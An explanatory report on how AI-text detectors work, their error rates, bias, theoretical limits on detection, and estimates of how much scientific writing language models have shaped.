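# Telling human from machine-written text in science and politics: what detection can show and how authenticity is being verified

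## What authentic text means and how detectors work

AI-text detection is the attempt to tell, from a text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model, or LLM, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word piece. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 made such programs available to the general public, and their output now reaches almost every institution that receives writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages that a crawler can reach and that have at least 500 characters of text contained machine-generated or machine-edited text, up from close to zero before 2022. Journals, conferences, regulators and parliaments now ask whether the texts they receive are authentic, but "authentic"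 can mean several things.

A water regulator might receive a letter opposing a planned rise in charges. The letter carries the name and address of a shopkeeper in the district and states that a similar rise in a neighbouring town closed eleven businesses. The regulator can ask who wrote it, which might be the shopkeeper, a trade association, a language model or some mixture. It can also ask whether the shopkeeper endorses the letter, meaning that she read it or at least agreed to its being sent in her name, and whether eleven businesses closed. The answers are independent. The shopkeeper may have written every word herself and be wrong about the businesses. A language model may have drafted an accurate letter that she then read and signed. Or a campaigner may have written the letter and taken her name from a directory, in which case a verdict of "human-written" would be correct even though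 the letter was fraudulent.

A detector is software that estimates from a text alone whether a language model wrote it, so it gives evidence only about who or what composed the words. How much that matters depends on what the text is for. A regulator needs to know that objectors exist and object when counting them, and whether the evidence is true when gathering it. Who composed the words matters most when the text is supposed to show the author's own judgement or skill, as a peer review does.

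People in politics and science have long put their names to text that others wrote or edited. Politicians deliver speeches drafted by speechwriters, and advocacy groups supply form letters for their members to sign. Scientists who write in a second language pay editors to rework their manuscripts, often heavily. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports a median of 196 edits per document in a sample drawn from 135,389 documents from a single editing company. In all these cases, the convention is that the named person is responsible for the text.

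Language models make it even harder to say who composed a text, because they can supply the ideas as well as the wording. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, therefore treat a text's ideas and its prose as separate things to detect. For example, a person can write out a model's argument in her own words, or the reverse.

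The biggest change is that writing now takes far less effort. A letter to a regulator used to take its sender an hour, which was evidence that she cared. If the letter argued well, that was some evidence that she knew the subject. Form letters took little effort, but their identical wording gave them away. A language model produces fluent, individually worded letters with almost no effort from the sender, so length, polish and variety are now weak evidence of conviction or competence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. From 2023 applicants had to attest that they had not used generative AI, yet a detector marked at least one essay as mostly machine-written for 56% of applicants in 2025. Essay quality rose after ChatGPT, especially in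 grammar, style and clarity, and a well-written essay became a weaker sign of how well the applicant writes unaided.

### How detectors work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or word pieces. At each step it takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The committee will meet on", the token "Monday" might get 20% and "Neptune" almost nothing. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Machine text therefore tends to consist of tokens that a language model rates as probable, with fewer improbable words than people use.

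One family of detectors measures this predictability directly. The simplest version, log-likelihood, runs the text through a language model, reads off the probability of each token that actually occurs and averages the logarithms. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, write the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it entropy:

entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all tokens before it)

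Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity, the more common term, is the exponential of entropy. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. In a corpus of mostly journalistic Czech, Al Ali and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.30 for human texts and 2.14 for texts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written to match them. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, so a cut-off that works for newspapers would wrongly classify many students' abstracts as machine-written.

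Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars try to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual tokens with the average probability of alternatives the model would have generated in the same places, so a passage stands out only if it is more predictable than its context would suggest. Binoculars uses two related models and divides the text's log-perplexity under one of them by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the division cancels much of its effect. Researchers call both methods "zero-shot" because they don't need labelled examples of human and machine text.

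The other family consists of classifiers. Their makers collect human texts, have language models write counterparts on the same subjects, and train a neural network to separate the two. The best-known commercial products are Pangram and GPTZero. Pangram's makers also use "hard-negative mining", which means they look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and train it again with those included. How GPTZero works is less clear, because descriptions of it differ. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) groups it with Pangram as a system trained on human texts and their machine-written counterparts, whereas the research organisation Epoch AI says it measures perplexity and how much perplexity varies across a text.

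Since 2026, another option has been to ask a general-purpose language model. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models a text and a simple request to judge it, with no web access and no samples for comparison. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. Ideas are harder for most models to judge. When people had written out a model's ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 recognised where the ideas came from in 98% of cases, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. The same method can also reveal who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous, never published reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, so an institution that checks its reviews this way could also identify reviewers it had promised to keep anonymous.

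All these methods use only the text. A later section covers watermarks, which are a different kind of evidence that a model's maker hides in the output, and the mathematical argument that detection from text alone has limits.

### Error rates and false accusations

A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold as machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so reducing false accusations means missing more machine-written text.

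An editor most wants to know how likely it is that a flagged text is machine-written. This depends on the detector's true and false positive rates and on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all those checked. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 texts, of which 5% are machine-written, and uses a detector with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 490 of the 500 machine-written texts and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about one in six of the 585 flagged texts is human-written. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, about 10 of 500 flagged texts, or one in fifty, would be human-written.

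| Machine-written share | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 490 | 95 | 16% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 490 | 9.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 98 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 25% | 1% | 2,450 | 75 | 3% |

The rarer machine-written text is, the less likely a flag is to be correct. A detector can work well when a quarter of the texts are machine-written, but when only 1% are, the same detector's flags may be no more likely to be right than wrong. The number of false flags also matters, because each one affects a person. Saha and colleagues point out that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS handled more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, and that a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct.

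### Accuracy on purely human and purely machine-written text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the reference point for independent testing of detectors. The two University of Chicago researchers took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four language models of the time write matching ones. Some of their results use thresholds tuned on the same texts used for testing, which overstates every detector's performance. The table below uses their fairer results, which apply one fixed threshold to all detectors. At that threshold, RoBERTa, an older open-source classifier, wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages.

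Newer tests use newer models. Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all from before 2022, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 more from short prompts. Saha and colleagues used peer reviews from 2017 and earlier and machine-written reviews of the same papers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test of 200 human and 200 machine texts. Desai and colleagues had by far the largest set of human documents, although one member of the team works for Pangram Labs.

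| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0.7% | Pangram 1.3–2.7%, GPTZero 0.3–2.9%, depending on the model |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 0 of 495, GPTZero 0 of 495 | Pangram 0 of 297, GPTZero 2 of 297 |
| Saha and colleagues | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 1% | Pangram 1.7%, GPTZero 4.2% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | neither flagged any of 200 | neither missed any of 200 |
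| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 0 of 9,687, Gemini 4 Carbon 1 of 9,687 | about 3% for each |

The leading commercial classifiers rarely flag human text in ordinary prose of a few hundred words, and they catch nearly all text that a model wrote from a plain request. Zero-shot detectors perform much worse. Saha and colleagues tried three, and the best, Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70% of the fully machine-written reviews. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars did hardly better than chance on real web pages, with almost equal true and false positive rates.

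A detector with a zero in the table may still produce false positives. With no errors in 495 texts, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, which would mean 57 wrongly accused authors in the journal example. With no errors in 9,687 texts, the upper limit falls to about 0.03%. These limits apply only to texts like the ones tested. Saha and colleagues warn that their human reviews come from a public dataset that the detectors' makers may have used in training, and the same could be true of the public reviews and novels in other tests.

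The false positive rate can also vary widely between tests of the same product. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gave a rate of 9.2% for the commercial detector Originality.ai, a competitor of Pangram. Jabarian and Imas found 0.1% a year later, and Epoch AI found 4% in 2026, with 16 of the 19 errors in fiction. The tests used different versions, thresholds and texts, so an institution cannot simply carry over a figure from someone else's test.

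Recent human writing is a harder case, because nobody knows for certain that it is human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any research abstract from 2013 to 2015. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Much of that must be real use of language models, but no one can say how much. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had classified as human and half as machine-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, even though both rarely err on benchmark texts. In 108 of those cases, Pangram classified the article as machine-written and GPTZero classified it as human.

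Detectors miss more machine-written text in science. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, the three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results overall, and 24% to 29% of the scientific passages. Mathematics is harder still. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector, reports that Pangram 4 catches 66% of proofs by leading models when they are given as plain text and its false positive rate is held at 0.1%. It catches 88% when given the LaTeX source, the typesetting code mathematicians write in.

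None of these figures covers AI-polished text, where a person wrote the content and a model then improved the wording. Detectors do worse on such text, as the conference cases discussed later show.

### Short texts

Many of the texts that public bodies receive are only a few sentences long. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human-written passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Excluding news, for which the study had only a handful of examples, Pangram missed up to 7% of the machine-written passages and GPTZero up to 20%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages.

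Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why length matters so much for detectors that measure predictability. The score is an average over tokens, and an average over few tokens is noisy. The spread of human scores shrinks with the square root of the length, so at a quarter of the length it is twice as wide. A threshold that sits 2.33 standard deviations above the human average on 200-token passages, for a false positive rate of 1%, sits only 1.16 standard deviations above it on 50-token passages. The false positive rate there is about 12%. In general:

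false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

where n₀ is the length at which the user set the threshold, z is the number of standard deviations at that length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the human average stays the same at every length. For Binoculars it does, and a threshold meant to give 5% at 200 tokens wrongly flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. For plain log-likelihood the human average drops in short passages, and the error goes the other way: the detector accuses almost no one and catches almost nothing.

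Setting a separate threshold for each text length corrects the false positive rate, but short texts still give detectors less evidence. With that rate fixed at 5%, Binoculars caught 11% of machine texts at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan calculate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. They propose that detectors return "insufficient evidence" below a certain length and advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. Their machine texts came from two small open models, and they did not test Pangram or GPTZero, so the exact numbers do not apply to commercial classifiers.

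### Writers in a second language

The most widely known objection to detectors is that they are biased against non-native English writers. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. Liang and colleagues traced the difference to perplexity, since writers with smaller vocabularies make more predictable word choices. When they had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, the false positive rate for those essays rose to 57%.

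That result was sound for the detectors of the time, most of which relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. It does not necessarily hold for later detectors or other languages. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found that text by non-native writers had higher entropy than text by native schoolchildren (3.48 against 3.19), apparently because mistakes in Czech word endings make a text less predictable. Three detectors of different types, one commercial, showed no systematic bias. On the original English essays, however, they still found lower entropy for the non-native writers, so a tool that relies on raw predictability would still put those writers at a disadvantage.

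The best evidence on current commercial classifiers in English comes from the admissions study. Isley and colleagues ran the detectors on essays written before ChatGPT, so any flag must be an error. GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants and Pangram for 0.3%, even though each applicant had submitted five or more. The researchers found no higher rate among international applicants or among those who had taken an English test. GPTZero had given them free access to its software, but the check is simple, and the detectors' makers are unlikely to have trained on the essays because they were private.

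Park and colleagues give reason for caution about other detectors. They ran 13 openly available ones, at their default settings, on manuscripts that non-native researchers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged practically none of the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT 25% and log-rank all of them. Editing by a native speaker raised the figure for Fast-DetectGPT to 32% and lowered it for another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it cannot show bias, and a detector that flags every manuscript has a useless threshold whoever the author is. It does show that style alone, with author and content unchanged, can change a verdict in either direction. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study also left out commercial detectors, which is a problem for journal editors because many scientists who submit papers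 do not have to write good English, unlike applicants to an American master's programme.

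## Whether reliable detection is possible in principle

Tests of existing detectors don't show whether someone could always build a better one, or whether better language models will eventually defeat every detector. Two groups at the University of Maryland published opposing papers on this in 2023. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues presented what they called an impossibility result in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection is nearly always possible with enough text. The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about how much text a detector gets and how different human and machine writing will remain.

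### A ceiling on every detector

Suppose that every possible text x of a given length has two probabilities: H(x), the probability that a person produces it, and M(x), the probability that a model does. Nobody could list these numbers, but the argument needs only one figure calculated from them, the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

TV is also the largest difference, across all sets of texts, in how often the two sources produce a text from the set. If a model opens 30% of its letters with "I am writing to express" and people open 20% of theirs that way, TV is at least 0.1. TV is 0 when both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 when they have no text in common.

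A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a collection of texts, namely those it flags. The model's probability of producing a flagged text is the true positive rate (TPR), and a person's is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore:

TPR − FPR ≤ TV

This holds for every detector, including those nobody has invented yet. Sadasivan and colleagues use it to limit the AUROC, a common summary of performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since TPR can exceed neither FPR + TV nor 1, adding up the area under that capped line gives:

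AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The last column below uses another standard result, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains. When half the texts are machine-written, the best possible detector misclassifies a share ½ × (1 − TV) of all the texts.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible error, half the texts machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
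| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

With a detector whose AUROC is 0.875, an editor who accepts one false accusation per hundred human-written texts would miss at least 49% of the machine-written ones.

One objection to the bound is that computers only approximate random sampling, by calculating each token choice from a starting number. A model can therefore produce only a limited set of texts, which makes the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text technically close to 1. But Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector that runs in a reasonable time can exploit this difference.

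The bound does not give the size of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV shrinks as models improve, and estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. The estimates fell as model size increased, but this grouping hides most differences in wording, so the real distances could be much larger. A later version of the paper uses the word "hardness" instead of "impossibility" and describes the shrinking distance as an assumption.

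Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that the same inequality lets a detector's measured performance set a minimum for TV. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram detected about 97% of machine texts without flagging any human ones, so TV was about 0.97 or more for texts of that kind. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular scientific authors, the detection rates imply a TV of at least about 0.7. The models in these tests are far more capable than GPT-2, yet their ordinary output is still easy to tell from human writing.

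### How evidence adds up

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time differs from a fair coin by a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1. One toss gives almost no evidence of which coin it is, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly be enough to tell. Chakraborty and colleagues apply this reasoning to text. Their main example is a social media account, where an investigator can read hundreds of posts from the same source, either a person or a program.

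Let δ be the TV for a single post. Some collection of posts then exists that the program hits with a probability δ higher than the person does. The investigator counts how many of the n posts fall into it and sets a threshold halfway between the counts expected from the two sources. If the posts are independent, the chance of ending up on the wrong side is at most exp(−nδ²/2) for either source. This chance shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the TV between whole sets of posts approaches 1 however small δ is. To reach an AUROC of ε, the proof gives:

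n ≥ (1/δ²) × ln(2/(1 − ε))

With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.95, this is 100 × ln 40, or about 369 posts. Halving δ would quadruple the number.

The exact figure depends on the assumption that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling, which is true only for some pairs of sources. Without that assumption, the same reasoning gives about 600 posts. But 22 posts are enough if one machine post in ten contains something that people never write and the rest are indistinguishable from human posts, even though δ is again 0.1. An AUROC of 0.95 is also a modest target for anyone making accusations. If the scores of human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to catching half of the machine-written sets at a false positive rate of 1%.

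Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how passage length affects detection, using news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs from the same source. They estimated that the best possible detector would improve from 0.58 when comparing single words to 0.97 when comparing six-word sequences. The six-word figure is probably too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a few hundred passages, so even two samples from the same writer would look different.

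Sadasivan and colleagues answered that texts from one source are not independent. A detector that misjudges someone's first paragraph will probably misjudge the second for the same reason. Chakraborty and colleagues had included a version of their theorem for dependent text, in which sentences on the same topic resemble each other to a degree ρ between 0 and 1. But this version helps only if the dependence is weak. With ten sentences per topic and δ = 0.1, its proof requires ρ below about 0.06.

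*Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025) deals with dependence between words more directly, by letting every token depend on all the earlier ones. It compares the probabilities that two language models assign to each token. If the models' predictions differ by some minimum amount on average, the rates of both kinds of error fall exponentially with the length of the text. Dependence is therefore not in itself an obstacle to reliable detection. However, the test needs the exact probabilities from both models, which a journal or regulator usually cannot get, and nobody has such probabilities for a human writer.

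The other objection was that a sender could mix human and machine text. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the sample-size argument to that case. If a share α of the supposed machine text is human-like, the difference per passage shrinks from δ to (1 − α)δ, and the amount of text needed for detection grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². If half of an account's posts are human-like, identifying it therefore takes four times as many posts as it would if none were.

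In practice the number of texts is often fixed, as when an author submits one paper or a shopkeeper sends a regulator one letter. Discussing student essays, Garland points out that the sample-size theorem guarantees nothing useful when there is a single text and δ is small. A longer text can only help an ideal detector, as Schnell notes, but the error may not fall towards zero unless human and machine writing keep differing as the text goes on. For example, if the rest of a letter is copied from a template, it adds no evidence about who wrote the letter.

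### Whether better training removes the difference

Later papers revived the impossibility argument by looking at how developers train language models. In the first and longest stage, called pretraining, a model learns to assign high probability to a huge body of mostly human text. The measure of its error is cross-entropy, the average of −log P over the tokens of that text. This splits into two parts:

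cross-entropy = entropy of human text + KL

The entropy of human text is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model, and training cannot reduce it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra error that comes from the model's probabilities being wrong. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training therefore lowers KL, and Pinsker's inequality links KL to the distance that limits detectors:

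TV ≤ √(KL/2)

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes from this that detection is a "transient phenomenon" and will work only until model output is close enough to human writing. David William Silva (2026) draws the same conclusion and calls the failure of detectors a mathematical consequence of the training objective.

Pinsker's inequality is correct, but its KL term must cover the whole text, and KL adds up over the tokens. Suppose a model's predictions are off by only 0.01 nats per token. Over 300 tokens, KL is 3, and the inequality limits TV to √1.5, or about 1.22. Since TV can never exceed 1, this bound is uninformative for a text of that length. A sharper bound, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, limits TV to 0.975, which barely restricts it. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a TV below 0.1 on 300 tokens, the error would have to fall below about 0.00007 nats per token.

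Silva does consider several texts from one source, and shows that the best detector's advantage grows at most with the square root of their number. He concludes that this gain is still outweighed as machine text becomes more like human text, but that is true only if KL per text falls faster than the number of texts grows. With four times as many texts, KL has to fall to a quarter to keep the limit unchanged. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) had already combined both effects in one formula. For a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine text that the best detector misses falls roughly as exp(−n × D), where n is the number of tokens and D is KL per token. Better models reduce D and longer texts increase n, so whether detection gets harder depends on which changes faster.

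The argument also covers only pretraining, whereas most machine-written text comes from chat models, which are trained further. People or other models rate a chat model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Nothing in this stage rewards using a phrase as often as people do. If raters slightly prefer a tidy summary at the end, the model may learn to add one almost every time. A chat model can therefore move away from the distribution of human writing while its answers improve. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly argue that when a model helps someone who writes poorly, the text is easier to detect because it is better than that person's usual writing and so differs from it.

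Machine text need not have this style. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that a model's voice comes from its training data, and that a model trained on Shakespeare would sound like Shakespeare. A developer could remove much of the chat style by training a model to match human writing, or one person's writing, instead of training it to please raters. Sadasivan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, in reply to critics who said that existing models write unlike any particular person. They replied that most public models are not designed to avoid detection, but that some commercial services are, and that these will improve along with the models. Paraphrasing already weakens detection. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, it lowered detectors' performance by about 15%, though longer passages were still easier to detect.

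The theorems described so far compare a model with one distribution of human writing, but an institution usually does not know how a particular sender writes. Garland shows that if the institution caps the false positive rate for every individual, the true positive rate can exceed that cap by no more than the TV between the model and the person who writes most like it. If that TV is 0.05 and the cap is 1%, a detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts, even if the model never improves.

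Garland's numbers are only illustrations, and recent tests suggest that such people are rare. The results of the test by Desai and colleagues are consistent with a false positive rate of at most about 0.03%. By Garland's averaging formula, no more than about one in 3,000 of the human texts could have come from people who write that much like the tested models. A low average rate is therefore achievable, but it doesn't guarantee a low rate for the few people whose natural style is close to a model's.

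### A comment, a review and a paper

These results can be turned into rough numbers for the texts that institutions receive. Suppose that each token adds a small, independent piece of evidence and that an ideal detector knows both distributions exactly. At a false positive rate of 1%, its true positive rate is then approximately

Φ(√(2 × n × D) − 2.33)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes four tokens for every three words.

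| Text | Tokens | Pinsker limit on TV, D = 0.01 | Caught, D = 0.01 | Caught, D = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-word comment | 80 | 0.63 | 14% | 3% |
| 350-word review | 470 | none | 77% | 9% |
| 9,000-word paper | 12,000 | none | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The limits matter most for the 60-word comment. They still allow detection today, since the low error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram on passages of under 50 words would require a D of roughly 0.1, ten times the higher value in the table. But if models came closer to human writing, short comments would be the first to become undetectable. Some already are, because a person or a model could easily write "I oppose this increase because my customers cannot afford it", and the sentence contains nothing a detector could use to tell which of them wrote it. If a regulator knew that a hundred 60-word comments came from one source,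 it could test them together, and at D = 0.001 an ideal detector would catch about 95% of such batches. Usually, though, the regulator is still trying to establish whether the comments share a source.

Whether a model-written 350-word review can be detected reliably depends on how the reviewer used the model. Saha and colleagues' results imply a TV of about 0.98 for reviews that a model wrote from a plain request, so the theorems don't rule out reliable detection in that case. They would matter if reviewers had models that closely imitated their own writing. Even then, a conference could pool evidence from several reviews that a reviewer produced in the same way. At D = 0.01, pooling four reviews would raise the ideal detection rate from 77% to over 99.9%.

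An ideal detector could identify a 9,000-word paper written entirely by a model unless the model matched human writing almost perfectly, because the paper contains so much text. If only a tenth of the wording came from a model and was scattered throughout, the evidence would be multiplied by (1 − α)², where α is the human-written share. That would leave a hundredth of the evidence, about as much as 120 tokens of pure machine text would provide. A detector would have a better chance if the machine-written tenth were a single section, because it could examine those 900 words separately.

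The theorems assume that each text comes from one of two sources, human or machine. Many papers, including Schnell's, have a more complicated history. He reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for his article and wrote portions of early drafts. He then rewrote most sections, asked two models to criticise the result and revised it again.

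## Journal articles: word counts, missing disclosures and invented references

As with Schnell's article, a person and several models now shape the wording of many scientific papers. Calling such a paper "human" or "machine" means little, but researchers can still measure how much language models have changed a whole literature. A corpus-level estimate gives the machine-written share of a large collection without identifying which items are machine-written. This works because a difference too small to settle anything about one text becomes clear across thousands, just as a few hundred posts can expose an automated account.

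### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, treated a literature as a mixture of human and machine text. (The first author, Weixin Liang, had also led the study of TOEFL essays.) For any word,

observed frequency = α × machine frequency + (1 − α) × human frequency

where α is the machine-written share. Suppose a word occurs in 2% of human sentences and 10% of machine sentences. If it turns up in 4% of this year's sentences, α is 25%, because 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

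Different words give slightly different answers, so the researchers used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α under which the observed sentences would be most probable. That is the α with the highest value of

Σ log(α × M(x) + (1 − α) × H(x))

where the sum runs over all sentences x. M(x) and H(x) are again the probabilities that a model and a person produce x, here worked out from word frequencies. The human frequencies came from papers from 2020, and the machine frequencies from text that the researchers had a language model produce.

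The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and machine sentences, with the machine share set between 0% and 25%. Its estimates of that share were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. They then applied it to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, taken from 15 Nature journals and from arXiv and bioRxiv, two servers where researchers post papers before peer review. For computer science abstracts, the estimate rose from 2.4% in November 2022, roughly the method's error, to 22.5% in September 2024. By then it had reached 7.7% for mathematics abstracts and 8.9% for abstracts in the Nature journals. These figures exclude simple spelling and grammar corrections.

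The weak point of this approach is its word frequencies for machine-written text, since nobody knows which models scientists use or what they ask them to do. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two groups applied the approach to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 18% and 35%.

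Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, estimated how many abstracts language models had affected without using any machine-written text for comparison. They applied to words the idea of excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. Suppose that past trends predict a word in 0.1% of this year's abstracts and it appears in 3%. In a million abstracts, that is 30,000 instead of the expected 1,000. If human habits have not changed, language models account for the extra 29,000, so they affected at least 2.9% of the abstracts. The true share can be much higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using that word.

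Kobak and colleagues examined 14 million abstracts published from 2010 to June 2024 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as the trend from 2021 and 2022 predicted. The more common word "potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that at least 4.5% of abstracts were written with the help of a language model. Counting abstracts that contained at least one of 222 rarer words raised this minimum to 11.1%, and a separate list of ten common words gave 11.0%. The published version later put the minimum for 2024 at 14%.

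Words also come into fashion for other reasons, but in earlier years the words that surged were mostly nouns tied to events, such as "ebola" in 2015 and "zika" in 2017. In 2024 almost all were style words, and two-thirds of these were verbs. Andrew Gray's *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reached a similar figure for that year, finding signs of language models in around 10% of published papers or slightly more.

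### Newer estimates and why they disagree

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the excess-word study, now think that such minimums were far too low. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against a predicted 33%. The gap of 17 points leaves out the abstracts that a model edited but that would have contained "these" anyway. Allowing for them gives a higher minimum:

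machine-affected share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For "these" this is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The formula gives the exact share if every paper a model has edited contains the word. No single word is that common, but nearly every edited paper will contain at least one word from a large enough set. The researchers chose the set that gave the highest minimum share with an acceptable margin of error, and used that minimum as their estimate.

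They applied this method to 1,194,287 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. For December 2025, they estimate that language models had affected 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The 2025 average for full papers was 37% in countries where most people speak English natively and 72% elsewhere.

These estimates depend on a prediction of what people would have written in 2025 without language models, made by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022 in a straight line. When the words are common, small errors in that prediction change the estimate a lot. In the word set the researchers used to compare countries, 95% of papers in 2025 contained at least one of the words, against a prediction of about 84%, which gives an estimate of 68%. If scientists had picked up some of the vocabulary from reading machine text and the true human figure were 88%, the estimate would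 fall to 58%. In a simulation, the method recovered the correct share to within two percentage points, but the researchers supplied the human frequencies directly, so this did not test the prediction. Surveys offer some independent support. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used language models to help with writing.

*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, by Richard She, a biologist in Singapore, reports a much lower figure. The study used Pangram to check the main text of papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, in passages of several hundred words. It flagged nothing in 1,000 papers from 2021. In 2025, 12.4% of papers had at least one flagged passage, usually in an otherwise human text, and 6 of 5,077 papers appeared to be entirely machine-written. The share of papers with a flagged passage was 32%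 for South Korean institutions, 26% for Chinese ones and 7.4% for American ones.

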